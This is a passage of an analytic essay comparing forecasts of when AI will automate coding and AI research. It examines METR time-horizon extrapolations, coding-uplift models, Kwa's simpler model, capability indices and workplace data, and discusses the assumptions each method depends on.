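Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method, which extends METR's trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work, measured by how long the best engineers take. He raised this to ten years on METR's suite because METR's tasks give better feedback than real ones and its human workers are slower than the best engineers, which makes $g$ 20 in the formula above. His 80% interval for the required horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years. That is nearly 14 doublings, which would take 50 months at the current rate. Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was six weeks.

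The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extends METR's trend to a required horizon, but adjusts the trend for changes in computing power, staff numbers and AI's own contribution to research. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", which could replace a company's entire coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, wondered whether this would require a horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. Those horizons are ten doublings apart, which would take three years at 3.6 months per doubling. The choice of growth curve mattered even more. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, replacing the accelerating curve with a steady exponential delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

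According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo had adopted, this brings the forecast forward by about six months. The shorter horizon and faster doubling times helped move Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

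If any of the first three assumptions fails, forecasters have to adjust the required horizon to account for it. That single number has to reflect missing kinds of task, lower success on similar tasks and a stricter standard of acceptable work, and nobody has measured it. Forecasters who extend the benchmark trend to that number also assume that the gap between benchmark tasks and real work stays stable.

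The required horizon may be shorter because long projects can be split up. Cotra suggests that many software projects lasting several months are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. Agents acting as managers could assign those tasks, though Cotra doubts this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might take two months. If that were the longest task an agent had to do alone, the wait in the formula would fall from 22 months to 13. But dividing a project well takes more judgment than writing the code, so $g$ could be larger for that task than for the rest.

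In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt treated reaching a long horizon and automating research as separate steps. Greenblatt thought agents were unlikely to do one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and unlikely to automate all AI research by then even if they did. If METR's current 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours, its trend reaches one month around May 2028, so the first judgment still looks reasonable.

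### Coding speed instead of horizons

By August 2026, the same forecasters had lost confidence in required horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method has "huge weaknesses", partly because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They preferred coding uplift, the number of times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies. In their simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

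$$T = d_u \log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift $u_0$ of 2, a doubling time $d_u$ of five months and a required uplift $u_{AC}$ of 20. This gives 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and an Automated Coder around May 2028.

Uncertainty about the target matters much less here, because raising the required uplift from 20 to the full model's 32 adds under four months. But the starting point matters a lot. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from METR's later trial, as roughly a lower bound, and starting there would lengthen the wait to 44 months. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would shorten it to 13 months.

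Uplift is how much AI speeds up real work, so this method doesn't need benchmark tasks to resemble the job. Its main weakness is that people judge their own speed-up poorly, as METR's first trial showed. Coding is also the easiest part of AI research to check.

To cover less checkable work, the AI Futures Model includes "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Lifland slightly raised the assumed rate of improvement in taste because of this work. However, P-Zero's tasks have checkable answers, so the forecast still depends on results from checkable tasks carrying over to the most open-ended skill in the model.

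### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts much earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for an AI that a company would choose to rely on instead of a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

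Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, perhaps 80% of it because of AI. They take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is what 80% of a doubling comes to on a log scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this by November at under 4%. The new dates come from several methods:

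| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels Anthropic reports for its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

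Several of these methods start from Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest date also comes from the small minority of simulated runs that match METR's estimate. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times the old pace, the same 80% share would put AI's contribution at about 1.2 times instead of 1.7, and different runs would match.

This forecast avoids the overlap problem by starting from the results of a real research organisation. But METR's public evidence measures those results with benchmarks, so the forecast still depends on benchmark scores reflecting useful progress. It also requires research taste to keep improving in step with those scores, which is a version of the stable-gap assumption.

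### METR's simpler model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa left out time horizons because the assumed change in difficulty from one doubling to the next could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model has two equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta} S^{1-\beta}, \qquad \ln\frac{f}{1-f} = v \ln\frac{CS}{E}$$

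$S$ is the efficiency of AI software and $S'$ is its rate of growth. $L$ is human labour, $C$ is computing power and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each gets more labour as $f$ rises. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computing power, and $\beta$ sets how much harder software is to improve as it gets better. The second equation links AI's capability to the share of tasks it automates. Capability is measured by $CS$, called effective compute. $E$ is the level of effective compute that automates half of all tasks, and $v$ sets how quickly further gains turn into automation.

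A rough calculation shows how much the forecast depends on $v$. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 AI had automated 25% to 50% of tasks and effective compute was growing 13-fold a year, the product of fivefold growth in software efficiency and 2.6-fold growth in computing power. Going from 40% to 99% automation raises the left side of the second equation by 5. With Kwa's range for $1/v$, 1.5 to 4.2, effective compute must grow by a factor of between $e^{7.5}$ and $e^{21}$. At 13-fold a year this takes 2.9 to 8.2 years, so 99% automation would arrive between late 2028 and early 2034. The full model, which also includes AI's help with research and slower growth in computing power after 2029, gives a median date of 2032.

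The model defines $f$ as a share of real research tasks, so it doesn't assume that agents perform equally well on benchmarks and at work, but it assumes that $v$ is the same for the last tasks as for the earlier ones. If the last tasks are mostly open-ended and progress on them is slower, $v$ would fall as $f$ rises. If AI never automated the last 10% of tasks, research labour could speed up at most tenfold. One of Kwa's suggestions for estimating $v$ is to correct time horizons for real work, but that estimate would again depend on how well benchmark results carry over to real work.

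### Extending a capability index

An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* can still track models after they score near the maximum on individual benchmarks, but forecasters must link a ten-point rise to some other measure before they can express it in hours or jobs.

In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. It put the index at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Three months later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. If the scale hadn't changed, the index had risen 13 points in three months, a gain that would take more than ten months at 15 points a year.

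Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate the productivity of the company's researchers. Computing power accounts for part of the growth in capability, so software progress has to be perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiments matter equally for software progress, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of the software speedup. Cotra raises this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up. Cotra also calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

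The squaring step depends heavily on labour's share. If software progress is 2.5 times as fast and labour's share is 0.5, labour productivity must rise about sixfold. With a share of 0.35, the top of the range in Kwa's model, it must rise 14-fold. With a share of 0.12, the bottom of that range, it would have to rise more than 2,000-fold, far more than Anthropic's staff report.

Forecasters who use an index also assume that open-ended skills rise along with scores on checkable tasks. Epoch AI itself urges caution about this assumption.

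### How the forecasts have done

Cotra's January 2026 forecast is one of the clearest tests of extrapolation. The longest horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set the median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. METR soon measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, which made the forecast look too low, and Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by December.

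METR's November record of 27 hours is close to the January median and far below the revised guess. But METR measured it on a new set of harder tasks, so the original forecast may still have been too low for the tasks Cotra had in mind. Either way, the forecast tests how well people can extrapolate horizons on checkable tasks, and it would have been just as accurate if agents had made no progress on open-ended work.

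*AI 2027* made broader predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. The August update gives 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are used and how they are averaged. Progress was much slower on how much AI speeds up software research, the measure closest to real work, though part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. These results are mild evidence that benchmarks and usefulness don't advance together, but the forecasters were grading their own scenario, partly with their own estimates.

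Some of the changes in these forecasts came from new modelling choices rather than new data. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mostly because its creators had changed how they modelled AI's help with research. Within a year, the forecasts had returned to 2027.

### Forecasting from workplace data

Naam argues that forecasters should use the data companies now publish about real tasks, because horizons inside OpenAI and Google are much shorter than the extrapolated ones. Using that data would avoid most of the assumptions about transfer. Naam's objection applies most directly to forecasts that set a required horizon, and less to the November update, which relies mainly on METR's evidence about Anthropic's research.

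But a forecast from workplace data needs a growth rate, and Naam's series for OpenAI runs only from June to October 2026. Such short series give uncertain forecasts. Extending the curves fitted to the March and October figures for OpenAI's delegated tasks gives a work-year horizon in under two years at 20% success, about four years at 50% and about 20 years at 80%. The four years would become three if March's success rate on the longer tasks were two percentage points higher, and a change in what staff delegate could cause that difference.

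A forecaster could instead take the starting horizon from workplace data and the growth rate from the benchmark. If the horizon starts at OpenAI's 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach a work-year horizon at 50% success around September 2029, a year later than on METR's benchmark. This method assumes only that the growth rate carries over from the benchmark, but it applies only to the kinds of task that OpenAI's researchers already give to agents.
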